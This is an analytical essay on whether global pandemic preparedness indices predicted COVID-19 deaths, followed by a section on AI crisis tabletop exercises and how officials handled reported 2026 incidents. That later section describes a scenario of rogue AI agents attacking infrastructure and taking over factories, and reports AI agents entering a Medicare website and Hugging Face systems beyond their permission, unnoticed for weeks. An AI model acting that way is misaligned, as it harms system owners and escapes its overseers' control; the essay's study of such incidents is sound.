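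Britain had the highest rapid response score in the world, 91.9 out of 100. Because it lost only 8.1 points in total, it must have earned at least 7.6 of the 15.7 points available for planning and at least 5.6 of the 13.7 available for exercises. At the time, officials had not finished acting on most of the lessons from Exercise Cygnus.

### The Joint External Evaluation

WHO and its partners developed the Joint External Evaluation after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016. Think Global Health says the evaluation is meant to help countries find their most critical gaps, and reported in 2020 that more than 100 countries had volunteered to be evaluated. A government first assesses itself, then outside experts visit and agree with the government on scores from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustained capacity). *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases*,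 a study of 96 countries, found an average score of 2.70. Countries scored highest on detection, averaging 3.23.

Experts visiting a country for an evaluation can ask to see a laboratory, while the GHS Index was limited to what governments published. But governments can decline an evaluation, and evaluations have no equivalent of the index's risk environment category.

The two sets of scores are very similar. Boyd, Wilson and Nelson (2020), in *Validation analysis of Global Health Security Index (GHSI) scores 2019*, found a correlation of 0.82 between them. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.) The scores agree partly because the index's researchers drew heavily on published evaluation reports. Their agreement doesn't show that either score measures readiness for a pandemic.

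Boyd, Wilson and Nelson therefore also compared index scores with the share of each country's deaths that communicable diseases caused before COVID-19. *Global mapping of epidemic risk assessment toolkits*, a later review, gives the correlation as −0.56, meaning that communicable diseases tended to cause a smaller share of deaths in countries with higher scores. This is encouraging, but most of those deaths came from familiar diseases that a working health service can prevent or treat in an ordinary year. A new virus also requires leaders to make unpopular decisions quickly.

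### The first comparisons with COVID-19

Abbey and colleagues used data as of May 15, 2020 to rank 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They averaged each country's ranks on cases per million people, deaths per million, tests per thousand and the share of patients who had recovered. The correlation between this ranking and the GHS Index ranking was −0.41, so countries near the top of the index tended to do worse. New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. The Netherlands, which ranked third in the world on the index, came last.

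The recovery rates in this ranking are unreliable. New Zealand's came out at 124 percent, which is impossible, and Britain's at 0.45 percent, presumably because Britain was not publishing a proper count of recoveries. Britain would have placed badly anyway, since it ranked 33rd of 36 on deaths per million.

Studies with larger samples found the same pattern. Haider and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that COVID-19 deaths per million correlated at 0.31 with the index and 0.37 with the Joint External Evaluation. Both correlations are weak, but countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths, not fewer. Baum and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 with the index by October 2020. Think Global Health adjusted for the age of each population and counted only the 50 days after a country's first death, and still found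 that higher scores went with more reported deaths.

The results of these studies depended on their timing. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and Britain over time. The correlation between index scores and death rates was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. The virus probably reached the busy, high-scoring countries of western Europe first, and much of eastern Europe had its worst wave the following winter. A correlation calculated in May 2020 therefore partly reflected which countries had the most air travel.

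### Trust

A much larger study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), compared 177 countries from the start of 2020 to September 30, 2021. It estimated how many people had actually caught the virus in each country and what share of them had died, then adjusted for conditions that a government cannot quickly change, such as the age of its population. It also found no meaningful link between either measure and the preparedness indices. Joseph Dieleman, a member of the team, said "We tortured the data looking for a relationship" in Devex's *How did pandemic preparedness measures get it so wrong*.

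Countries where more people trusted the government, or trusted each other, had fewer infections, and so did countries with less corruption. Among middle-income and high-income countries, those with more trust or less corruption also vaccinated more of their people. The team calculated that, if trust itself caused the difference in infections, the world would have had about 13 percent fewer infections with every country at or above Denmark's level of trust in government, and about 40 percent fewer with every country at or above its level of trust between people.

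The assumption that trust reduced infections is hard to check. People may follow rules more readily when they trust whoever makes them. But a government that handles crises competently also earns trust, and its competence might be what kept infections down. In Britain in 2020, trust in the government fell much faster than compliance, which suggests that distrust does not immediately make people stop following the rules.

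Inequality is another possible explanation. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, argues that economic inequality predicted bad pandemic outcomes where preparedness scores did not, both within and between countries. Inequality and distrust often occur together, so it is hard to separate their effects by comparing countries.

### How age and missing deaths can reverse a correlation

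Older people were far more likely to die of COVID-19, and rich countries have older populations. Rich countries also test more people and record causes of death more carefully. Both differences make well-prepared countries look worse than they were.

Suppose a disease kills only people over 65, and in a reference country it kills 1 percent of them. Three invented countries have index scores of 30, 50 and 80.

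| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index score | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| People over 65 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Actual deaths per 100,000 people | 150 | 170 | 190 |
| Share of those deaths officially recorded | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Reported deaths per 100,000 | 15 | 85 | 190 |
| Deaths expected at the reference rate | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.95 |

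Countries with higher index scores tended to have fewer deaths relative to the number expected from their age structure, with a correlation of −0.96. Country A lost three times as many people as expected for its young population, while C did slightly better than the reference country. Without the age adjustment, the order of the countries is reversed. The correlation between the index score and reported deaths is almost exactly 1, which makes preparation look harmful. Counting all the deaths narrows the gap between the countries, but C still has the most.

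The result now depends heavily on the estimate for A, which recorded only a tenth of its deaths. If A actually lost 50 people per 100,000, a third of the first estimate, its ratio falls from 3.0 to 1.0 and the correlation weakens to −0.17. Researchers comparing real countries have the same problem, because the countries with the lowest scores often have the poorest death records.

### Correcting for age and missing deaths

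Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made both corrections for 183 countries. They used excess mortality, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times, which does not require a doctor to have diagnosed COVID-19. Their estimates for 2020 and 2021 came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research center at the University of Washington. For each country they then calculated

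excess deaths ÷ Σ (reference death rate at age *i* × number of people of age *i*),

which is the last row of the table above with more age groups. The United States served as the reference country, and using any of 21 others instead made almost no difference.

The correlation between index scores and excess mortality was 0.11 before the age correction, too weak to distinguish from chance, and −0.39 after it. The negative correlation remained after separate adjustments for national income and for how strict each government's restrictions had been. Because governments could have raised their 2021 scores during the pandemic, the analysis was also run with 2019 scores, and the result changed little.

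Risk environment had the strongest correlation of the six categories, at −0.59. The others ranged from −0.21 to −0.34. The team tested each category separately, and countries that do well in one tend to do well in the rest, so these correlations don't show how much each category contributed by itself.

Countries whose people had more confidence in their government had fewer excess deaths, even after the team adjusted for income. But the team found no such link for trust in the government's medical advice.

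One of the 37 indicators covers whether countries exercise their response plans. Its correlation with excess mortality was −0.12, which could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence against exercises, because the indicator doesn't measure whether countries fixed the problems their exercises revealed.

Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with excess mortality estimates from WHO and The Economist and no longer found a link between the overall score and deaths. Only a higher risk environment score still predicted fewer deaths. For countries with scores below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times as high as WHO's, similar to the gap between the two estimates for country A.

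The team prefers the IHME figures because WHO and The Economist seem to rely more on officially reported deaths, which undercount badly in poorer countries. This argument is fair, and a later paper, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, supports it by showing that better-prepared countries recorded more of their infections and deaths. But for most of Africa and much of Asia, all three estimates come from statistical models, because nobody counted the deaths. The result therefore depends on which model is right about those countries.

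The team also had an interest in the outcome. Several members worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped build the index, and two worked for the Gates Foundation, which helped fund it. To its credit, the team published the analysis that undercut its main finding.

### Islands

New Zealand, Iceland and many Pacific states had modest or low preparedness scores and few deaths. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson suspected that including such places obscured a relationship between scores and deaths that held elsewhere. Their study, first circulated in 2024 and published in BMJ Open in December 2025, analysed 47 islands separately from 142 other countries and territories. It compared 2019 scores with age-adjusted excess mortality, adjusting for income and corruption.

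Among the non-islands, higher scores predicted fewer deaths. A country that would otherwise have lost 100 people per 100,000 could expect to lose about 27 fewer if its score were ten points higher. The full model, which included income and corruption, explained 48 percent of the variation in excess mortality between these countries. Among the islands, scores did not predict deaths. The islands lost 59 people per 100,000 on average, compared with 193 elsewhere.

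Boyd, Baker and Wilson credit border controls, which are much easier to enforce on an island. If anything, the GHS Index scored such controls the wrong way round, because one indicator gave countries more points if they had not recently restricted trade or travel over a disease. The three researchers want future editions to treat border control as a form of preparedness.

In preliminary results from 2024, exercising response plans was among the indicators most closely linked to fewer deaths in non-island countries, but it was not in the analysis by Ledesma and colleagues. The evidence on whether countries that run exercises do better is mixed, and none of it separates the effect of the exercises from the effect of having a government that chose to run them.

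The study also classifies Britain as an island, which puts it in the group for which the index had no predictive value. But the geographical explanation does not fit Britain, which kept its borders open and had a high death toll.

### National income and the newest test

Rich countries have better hospitals, better records and higher index scores, so a study that adjusts poorly for income may attribute the effects of wealth to preparedness. Dieleman and several of his co-authors made this criticism in 2024, and Ledesma and colleagues published a reply the next month. The form of the adjustment matters because an extra $1,000 per person makes a much bigger difference in a country with $2,000 per person than in one with $60,000. Boyd, Baker and Wilson allowed for this by using the logarithm of income, and they still found a link between index scores and deaths outside the islands.

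The index did less well in a July 2026 study by Jang, Choi and colleagues, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*. The study covered 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, which avoided modeled deaths but tilted the sample towards richer countries. The researchers projected the 2015–2019 trend forward and measured how far actual deaths exceeded it, as a share of expected deaths. This roughly corrects for age, because older populations have more expected deaths.

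Across all 59 countries, those with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but there was almost no difference from 2022 onwards. When Jang and colleagues analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened in both groups, and in most years it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Advanced economies scored 57.9 on average and emerging ones 47.4, so much of the overall correlation came from the difference between the two groups. Splitting the sample also leaves fewer countries in each group, which makes a real but modest link harder to detect.

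Only two of the six categories, early detection and risk environment, had a statistically significant link with excess mortality in 2021. Hospital capacity mattered less than Jang and colleagues expected. The link with early detection is plausible, given how much slow testing harmed the United States and Britain in early 2020. But the categories overlap so much that Jang and colleagues advise against treating their effects as separate.

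Their data also give some idea of how many COVID-19 deaths countries missed. After the team subtracted official COVID-19 deaths from excess deaths, almost nothing remained in the advanced economies, but deaths in a typical emerging economy were still about 10 percent above normal in 2020 and 2021. The team attributes this remainder mainly to disrupted health care, but undiagnosed COVID-19 deaths would look the same in these data.

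| Study | Countries | Outcome | Did higher scores go with better results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey and colleagues | 36 | Rank on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries, May 2020 | No, with worse ones |
| Boyd and colleagues (2020) | 195 scored | Share of deaths due to communicable diseases before COVID-19 | Yes |
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177 | Infections and share of infected who died, to September 2021 | No meaningful link |
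| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | Age-adjusted excess mortality, 2020–2021 | Yes with one set of estimates, no with two others |
| Boyd, Baker and Wilson | 189 | Age-adjusted excess mortality, 2020–2021 | Yes outside islands, no on islands |
| Jang and colleagues | 59 | Excess deaths as a share of expected deaths, 2020–2024 | Yes overall in 2020–2021, weakly or not at all among similar economies |

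### Does it matter if an index cannot predict?

The index's makers say they never meant it as a forecast. Ledesma and colleagues call it "an inventory of the resources and plans available within each nation". But the makers did expect the scores to indicate something about risk, since governments would otherwise have had little reason to raise theirs.

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, give the fullest defense of the indices. They point out that no single number captures every aspect of success in a pandemic, including deaths, schooling, jobs and fairness. A country may do badly in the first wave and well with vaccines, and a two-year death total mixes the two. They also doubt that comparing countries at one moment can reveal cause and effect in something so complicated.

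Stoto and colleagues base their main argument on the purpose of the scores. WHO created its scoring tools so that countries could hold each other to their treaty obligations and direct money to the worst gaps. For that purpose, a score only has to identify capacities that are "necessary, but not sufficient" for a good response. Stoto and colleagues accept that leadership and trust matter a great deal, but they argue that countries cannot hold one another accountable for having them. For example, one government can reasonably ask another to build a laboratory, but not to elect a better president.

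The claim that preparedness is necessary is the weak point. Think Global Health argued in 2020 that a high rank seemed unnecessary as well as insufficient. Its example was Vietnam, one of the most successful countries that year despite ranking 50th on the GHS Index, 59th in the Joint External Evaluation and 104th for access to health care. New Zealand had a detection score of 36.7 and did better still. Stoto and colleagues could reply that both countries built up what they lacked very fast. The GHS Index team found that some countries developed capacity during the pandemic. If so, a determined government could make up for a low 2019 score within weeks, and its determination mattered more than where it started.

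Poorer countries may still have good reason to use the scores, for example in planning measles control. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation* found that the scores were of little use for predicting COVID-19 deaths, but that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates from other infectious diseases. Boyd, Baker and Wilson cite a study of 191 countries in which those with better index scores avoided declines in childhood vaccination between 2020 and 2022.

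### What the later studies leave unexplained

Correcting for age and missing deaths largely removed the early finding that preparation did harm, and the corrected data probably show a modest average benefit. A correlation of −0.39 means that index scores account for about 15 percent of the variation between countries. Large exceptions are therefore possible, and the largest is the top-ranked country.

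Patel and Sridhar (2021) pointed out in *Toward better pandemic preparedness* that two years after the first edition, the United States had the highest death toll in the world, at more than 700,000. They added that Britain had recorded seven times the 20,000 deaths that its chief scientific adviser had said would be a good outcome. Part of the American total reflects a large population and fairly good records, but the United States also did poorly on corrected figures. Ledesma and colleagues ranked it 41st among 57 high-income countries on age-adjusted excess mortality. Most of these countries count deaths well, so age and missing records explain little of its position.

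No set of category weights could have put New Zealand ahead of the United States in 2019, because New Zealand scored lower in all six categories. Even on risk environment, the category that best predicted deaths, the United States ranked 19th in the world and New Zealand 23rd. The detailed data did contain some warnings about the United States, which received a zero for public confidence in government and ranked 175th of 195 on access to health care, but its scores on other indicators outweighed them.

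Comparing American states avoids many of the problems with comparing countries, because the states share a national government and use similar death certificates. Boyce (2023), in *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, tested two indices of state preparedness against deaths in three periods of 2020. In the first period, states rated as better prepared reported more COVID-19 deaths, possibly because the virus reached some states much earlier than others. In the second, higher scores on one index were associated with lower excess mortality. Boyce found no other significant associations. Overall, the study gives little evidence that the kind of preparedness these indices measure protected states.

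Baum and colleagues give a simple example of a country having a capacity but failing to use it. The United States earned a high score for training epidemiologists, but political interference then kept the CDC from applying what they knew. The country also had the world's best score for early detection, 98.2, a few months before the CDC's test kits failed and federal rules held back other laboratories. Both scores may have accurately described the capacity the country had.

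The second edition of the index, published in 2021 after a close review of what had gone wrong, added measures such as government effectiveness. The United States still came first, although its score fell to 75.9. Government effectiveness was a sensible addition, since it had a correlation of −0.60 with age-adjusted excess mortality. But it describes how well a government usually works, and the American government usually works well enough to earn a respectable score. To predict the response of 2020, the index would have needed a question about the president in office that year.

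### The 2026 African edition

The newest edition covers only Africa. The Brown University Pandemic Center (2026) announced it on July 22, 2026, on behalf of a coalition of African and international organizations. Researchers answered 190 questions about each of 54 countries. The average score rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5, and 52 countries gained at least one point.

The GHS Index's makers now explain the limits of their scores more openly. *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026) says, under the heading "Measuring capacities not predicting outcomes", that scores cannot show how leaders will use their countries' capacities or whether citizens will trust those leaders. The makers have also stopped ranking countries. They still write that most countries with strong capacities had lower death rates during COVID-19. The studies that analyse islands separately or use IHME's estimates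 support that claim, but Jang and colleagues, writing the same month, found little sign of it among countries at similar levels of development.

African countries improved most on detection, by 20 points, which is good news if detection matters as much as Jang and colleagues think. Risk environment was the only category to decline, by 1.7 points since 2021 and 3.3 since 2019. The index's researchers finished collecting data in January 2026 and warn that the scores may not yet reflect cuts in American and European aid, which had paid for some of the laboratories and staff they counted.

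## What AI crisis exercises assume, and how officials acted in the AI incidents of 2026

Governments and research groups have prepared for AI crises mostly by running exercises, many of which resemble the pandemic tabletops. In mid-2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) got into computer systems they were not supposed to enter. These incidents did very little harm compared with COVID-19, but companies and officials had to decide whom to tell, how quickly, and what to say in public, which are decisions that exercise organizers usually make for the players.

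### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), published by the American policy research organization RAND, describes one such exercise in detail. Its scenario, called Robot Insurgency, was run four times over two months, beginning in the spring of 2025. Each run was a two-hour tabletop exercise designed for 10 to 16 people. The players acted as the principals of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president in a security crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

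In the first of the scenario's two turns, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Other countries suffer similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have established that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

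The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had gone rogue, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. A government cannot easily mobilize against China and ask for its help at the same time, so players in all four runs wanted a faster way to trace attacks by AI. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

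In every run, players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which machines were most at risk, and private companies, some of them foreign, would have to do much of the work. The players were more skeptical about orders than the Clade X committee was. But they only discussed the problem, and nobody ordered a shutdown and then had to deal with a manufacturer who refused.

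The players were a more mixed group than in the pandemic tabletops. Of the 50 places across the four runs, 7 went to current or former senior decision makers in government, 10 to other current or former government staff, and 33 to analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had nine junior analysts and no senior decision makers. Smith and colleagues report several findings as common to all four runs. Those findings may be robust, or the scenario may have led everyone to much the same answers, whoever was playing.

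The players represented the interests and responsibilities of their assigned positions, but RAND told them they were not bound to these or to "the model of any former or current occupant". A player acting as defense secretary could therefore ignore the actual secretary's thinking, promises and feuds.

Smith and colleagues do not explain this instruction, but their description of the format suggests some reasons. The exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation, so players have no time to study a particular cabinet member. RAND wanted many kinds of people to take part because experts disagree about what advanced AI would do. A junior analyst, for example, may have good ideas about power grids without being able to imitate a treasury secretary. The exercise was meant to collect the questions, capabilities and plans that a government would want in such a crisis, not to predict what a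 particular administration would do. Some players were serving officials, who may have preferred not to impersonate their bosses.

These choices are reasonable for RAND's purpose, but they in effect ask for idealized actors. The organizers of the pandemic exercises created such actors mostly by accident, through the guest list and the timetable. RAND told players to assume that national politics would be much as it was at the time, so a well-informed player could raise political obstacles, but no player was required to.

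The players also advised a president who did not take part. RAND had written turn 2 beforehand, so the agents spread whatever the players advised. At the end the facilitator asked the players to reconsider their earlier advice. This is useful, but it teaches them only whether the advice still seems wise, because they cannot see what would have happened if a president had followed it late or not at all.

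The starting point made their task easier too. Because the scenario opened with 26 people dead, no player had to decide whether the event was serious enough to alert a cabinet member. RAND deserves credit for making the attacker hard to identify in turn 1, but the players were given the attacker's identity a week later. Players discussed how the public would react in only two of the four runs, and they disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines or to stop them from doing so.

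RAND plans to run the scenario again with changes, such as giving players a better way to trace the attack or a ready-made plan to criticize. Comparing those runs with the first four would suggest which capabilities help, at least among players who want to use them.

### A government that had funded the developer

RAND's European branch ran a more awkward scenario with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior government officials played cabinet members over two turns.

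In turn 1, criminals are using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded the company that made it, so to act against the company, they have to admit a mistake and damage a business that the country regards as a strategic asset. In turn 2, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Any influence the government had over the first company no longer solves the problem.

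This design gives officials a reason to hesitate, which most of the pandemic tabletop exercises lacked. Players can delay without having to portray someone foolish or malicious. A minister who supported the subsidy last year has an interest in believing that the danger is exaggerated, much as leaders in early 2020 had an interest in believing that the virus would pass.

The organizers also gave the government in the exercise no trustworthy way to test the model, so the players had to rely on the company's own risk assessment, which might be biased. Participants wanted governments to be able to evaluate models independently, and suggested using public funding and purchasing contracts to get more information from developers.

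The officials spent much of their time debating whether they were in a crisis and at what point a rise in AI-enabled cyberattacks stops being a routine problem for technical staff and becomes a national emergency. Afterwards they asked for agreed thresholds, because the debate had taken time they might have used to respond. The players in Crimson Contagion did not have to decide whether they were in an emergency, since the health secretary in their scenario had already declared one.

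Organizers of the European exercises cast people one level above their real jobs. Senior officials know how ministries work and how slowly international negotiations move, but they have less experience of facing voters. The players complained that international negotiations would be too slow. Shamir and colleagues say little about elections, parties or the press, and it is hard to tell whether the players ignored these subjects or the summary of the findings left them out.

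In a later incident close to the scenario, a hacker from China allegedly used AI tools, some built on Chinese models such as DeepSeek, to steal data on tens of thousands of customers of South Korean banks, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026).

### Games with opposing sides

Intelligence Rising dates from 2018 and is older than the other AI exercises. Teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and technology companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop extremely powerful AI. The game's makers call it a tabletop exercise, but it is a wargame, because the teams compete against each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

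Governments in these games behaved much more like the real governments of 2020 than those in the pandemic tabletops did. They made policy slowly and mostly in reaction to events. Companies told governments they cared about safety, but often gave it low priority internally. Players agreed to slow down, but had trouble trusting each other, and deception was common. American elections disrupted long-term plans. Governments and the public were constantly catching up with the previous generation of AI.

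The friction came from giving players incompatible goals, so the organizers did not need to instruct anyone to be slow. A team playing a company wants to win the race, so it has a reason to reassure the government and carry on. A team playing a government has rivals to watch and too little information about what the companies are doing. A committee of advisers who all want to solve the same problem does not have these conflicting goals.

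The evidence for these findings is fairly weak. An outside expert interviewed the game's three lead facilitators about what they remembered, and those facilitators then helped write the paper. One purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so players and facilitators may have paid more attention to things going wrong.

The facilitators also found that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. This weakens their finding that elections which move the presidency to the right can harm AI policy. If many players were more comfortable playing Democrats, they may have played Republican presidents as caricatures, which may have caused part of the harm. The finding that China was generally more consistent and rational about reducing risk is open to similar doubt, since probably few of the players had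 worked for the Chinese government.

The AI Futures Project, a research group, also used games, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises to write *AI 2027*, a scenario describing how AI might overtake human abilities within a few years. These exercises helped shape a forecast, whereas the organizers of Event 201 at Johns Hopkins insisted that they had made none. If the people playing presidents and company heads in such games are bolder, calmer or more reckless than the real ones, the error can pass into the forecast.

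A smaller exercise combined opposing interests with poor information. On April 8, 2025, at a symposium in Washington, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, gave participants unclear intelligence suggesting that an AI company might have lost control of a system. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes later signs of foreign interference and hints that China had developed AI with human-level abilities in every area. Participants played American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign governments including China's, and each had its own priorities and blind spots. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events. The organizers published little about what each team decided, so the exercise is better evidence that designers can easily include such difficulties than of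 what participants learn from them.

| Exercise | Players | What they knew | What limited their decisions | When play began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts, as the US president's advisers | Attacker unknown, then identified after a week | Players' own doubts about shutting down machines | After 26 deaths |
| RAND's European exercises | Senior officials, as cabinet members | The developer's own account of the risks | Public money already spent on the developer, then a model outside its control | With criminals already using the model |
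| Intelligence Rising | Mixed groups, as rival governments and companies | What rivals chose to reveal | Opposing teams | Before anyone had built the most powerful AI |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Symposium participants, as agencies and foreign governments | Unclear intelligence | Agencies with different priorities | At the first sign of trouble in a laboratory |

### Exercises with the companies

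The companies that build advanced AI are both the likely source of an incident and the best source of information about it, so their part in exercises deserves separate attention. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American computer networks, ran the first joint government and industry exercise on an attack involving an AI system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reports that more than 50 specialists from the American government, other governments, and companies including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia.

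The agency did not disclose the scenario, which is normal for such exercises, so outsiders cannot check whether it assumed idealized officials. Clayton Romans, one of the agency's associate directors, said the exercise had helped the agency learn whom to contact in the private sector when something went wrong, and had helped companies learn whom to contact in government. He planned to use the lessons in a written guide to handling AI security incidents. Knowing whom to contact matters because Crimson Contagion and the real response to COVID-19 both suffered when people did not know whom to call.

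The US Army held its second AI tabletop exercise on April 27, 2026, with senior executives from more than a dozen businesses, including Google, OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. The Army wanted advice on where to invest in automated cyber defenses, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). The executives know the technology well, but several of their companies sell such defenses, so their advice is likely to favor buying them.

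The companies also run their own exercises. Curi reported on October 9, 2026 that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI told her that its teams discuss a range of scenarios without treating them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

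The planners of these exercises assumed flawed politicians. They expected Democrats to gain strength in the November elections and then move quickly to shut AI down, and they expected an aging Congress to be out of its depth. They also expected an economy that depends on AI investment to suffer, and harmful open-weight models to remain available whatever Congress did. The companies responded mainly by hurrying to educate members of Congress, to influence the laws that would follow a disaster.

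The planners may be right about Congress, though a Democratic aide told Curi that Washington can put party differences aside in a real crisis, as it did during COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis. The events of 2020 partly support both views, since Congress passed emergency money quickly but the public soon divided by party.

Curi describes the companies planning for how other people will react to a disaster. She does not mention them rehearsing their own response, including how soon staff would notice that an agent had done something wrong, how long they would take to tell the victim, and whom they would tell. The companies may practice this separately, as most large businesses do for ordinary cyberattacks. But if they leave it out, they are assuming that they would respond well, just as the health specialists who organized the pandemic exercises assumed that health authorities would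 put out accurate messages.

### Who knew about the Medicare breach, and when

On September 23, 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed in a speech at the United Nations that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him saying that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

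Two months later the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build a timeline. Dates in the table are Australian.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | An internal OpenAI agent, working on a question about medical spending, gets into the portal | 0 |
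| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The staff confirm that the site had a security weakness | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | 92 |
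| September 24 | The public learns of it | 97 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days. Its security team seems not to have known about the incident for about the first 54. The team found it while reviewing what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards, so OpenAI might have been expected to watch it more closely, but noticing one wrong action among billions of runs is technically hard.

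The next 29 days are harder to excuse because OpenAI had the incident on record by then, though it may have spent the time checking the facts or sorting through other incidents from the same review. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the late disclosure, and that three other government systems might have been affected.

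According to the Australian government, OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public (Gulf News, *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’*, 2026). An independent researcher who finds a flaw in a website would normally write to this kind of address. The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and said that OpenAI had found no sign that its model had reached patient records. This was a conventional way to report a flaw, but OpenAI had more to report, since its own AI had entered a government system without anyone there knowing.

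OpenAI had taken part in the American exercise of 2024, where one of the main benefits was working out whom to contact. Yet it evidently had no better contact in the Australian government than a public inbox. One four-hour session with American officials could hardly have given the company contacts in every country.

Officials in Canberra then took nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office. Staff found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, in a daily check of the inbox, and a weekend followed. On Monday the agency's head of cybersecurity told other technology executives about a possible weakness, and by Tuesday his staff had confirmed it. Each of these steps is defensible, because a public inbox attracts false alarms and an official who alerts the prime minister to every unconfirmed tip will soon be ignored.

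After staff confirmed the weakness, though, about four more days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office. Australia's AI Safety Institute also waited the full nine days to hear. The agency that received the email seems to have treated it as an ordinary technical matter for as long as it could, a difficulty the European players had talked about. They debated whether a problem was a national crisis with a cabinet briefing in front of them, whereas the person who opened OpenAI's email had to recognize the same question in a message about a website flaw.

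The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to, a concern that none of the exercises seems to have covered. Unlike players in a two-hour exercise, officials may have to manage an announcement as well as the problem, and the announcement sometimes gets more of their attention.

Once Albanese knew about the breach, he criticized OpenAI by name in front of the world's governments and called the breach unacceptable. The government set up a task force, ordered a rapid review by its agencies, and planned AI safety legislation for 2027. According to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026), an inquiry would also examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

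His motives probably agreed with his duty. OpenAI is a foreign company, the harm was small, and the government had been the victim, so he risked little by rebuking the company publicly. The ministers in the European scenario, however, had paid for the model that caused the trouble. The comparison suggests that the same official might be frank in one case and evasive in the other, and that organizers who want to predict officials' behavior should first consider what those officials stand to lose.

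### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI did not notice its agent's days-long activity until after somebody had notified the FBI. Other sources told Bloomberg that the attack itself took hours and would have taken a human hacker weeks.

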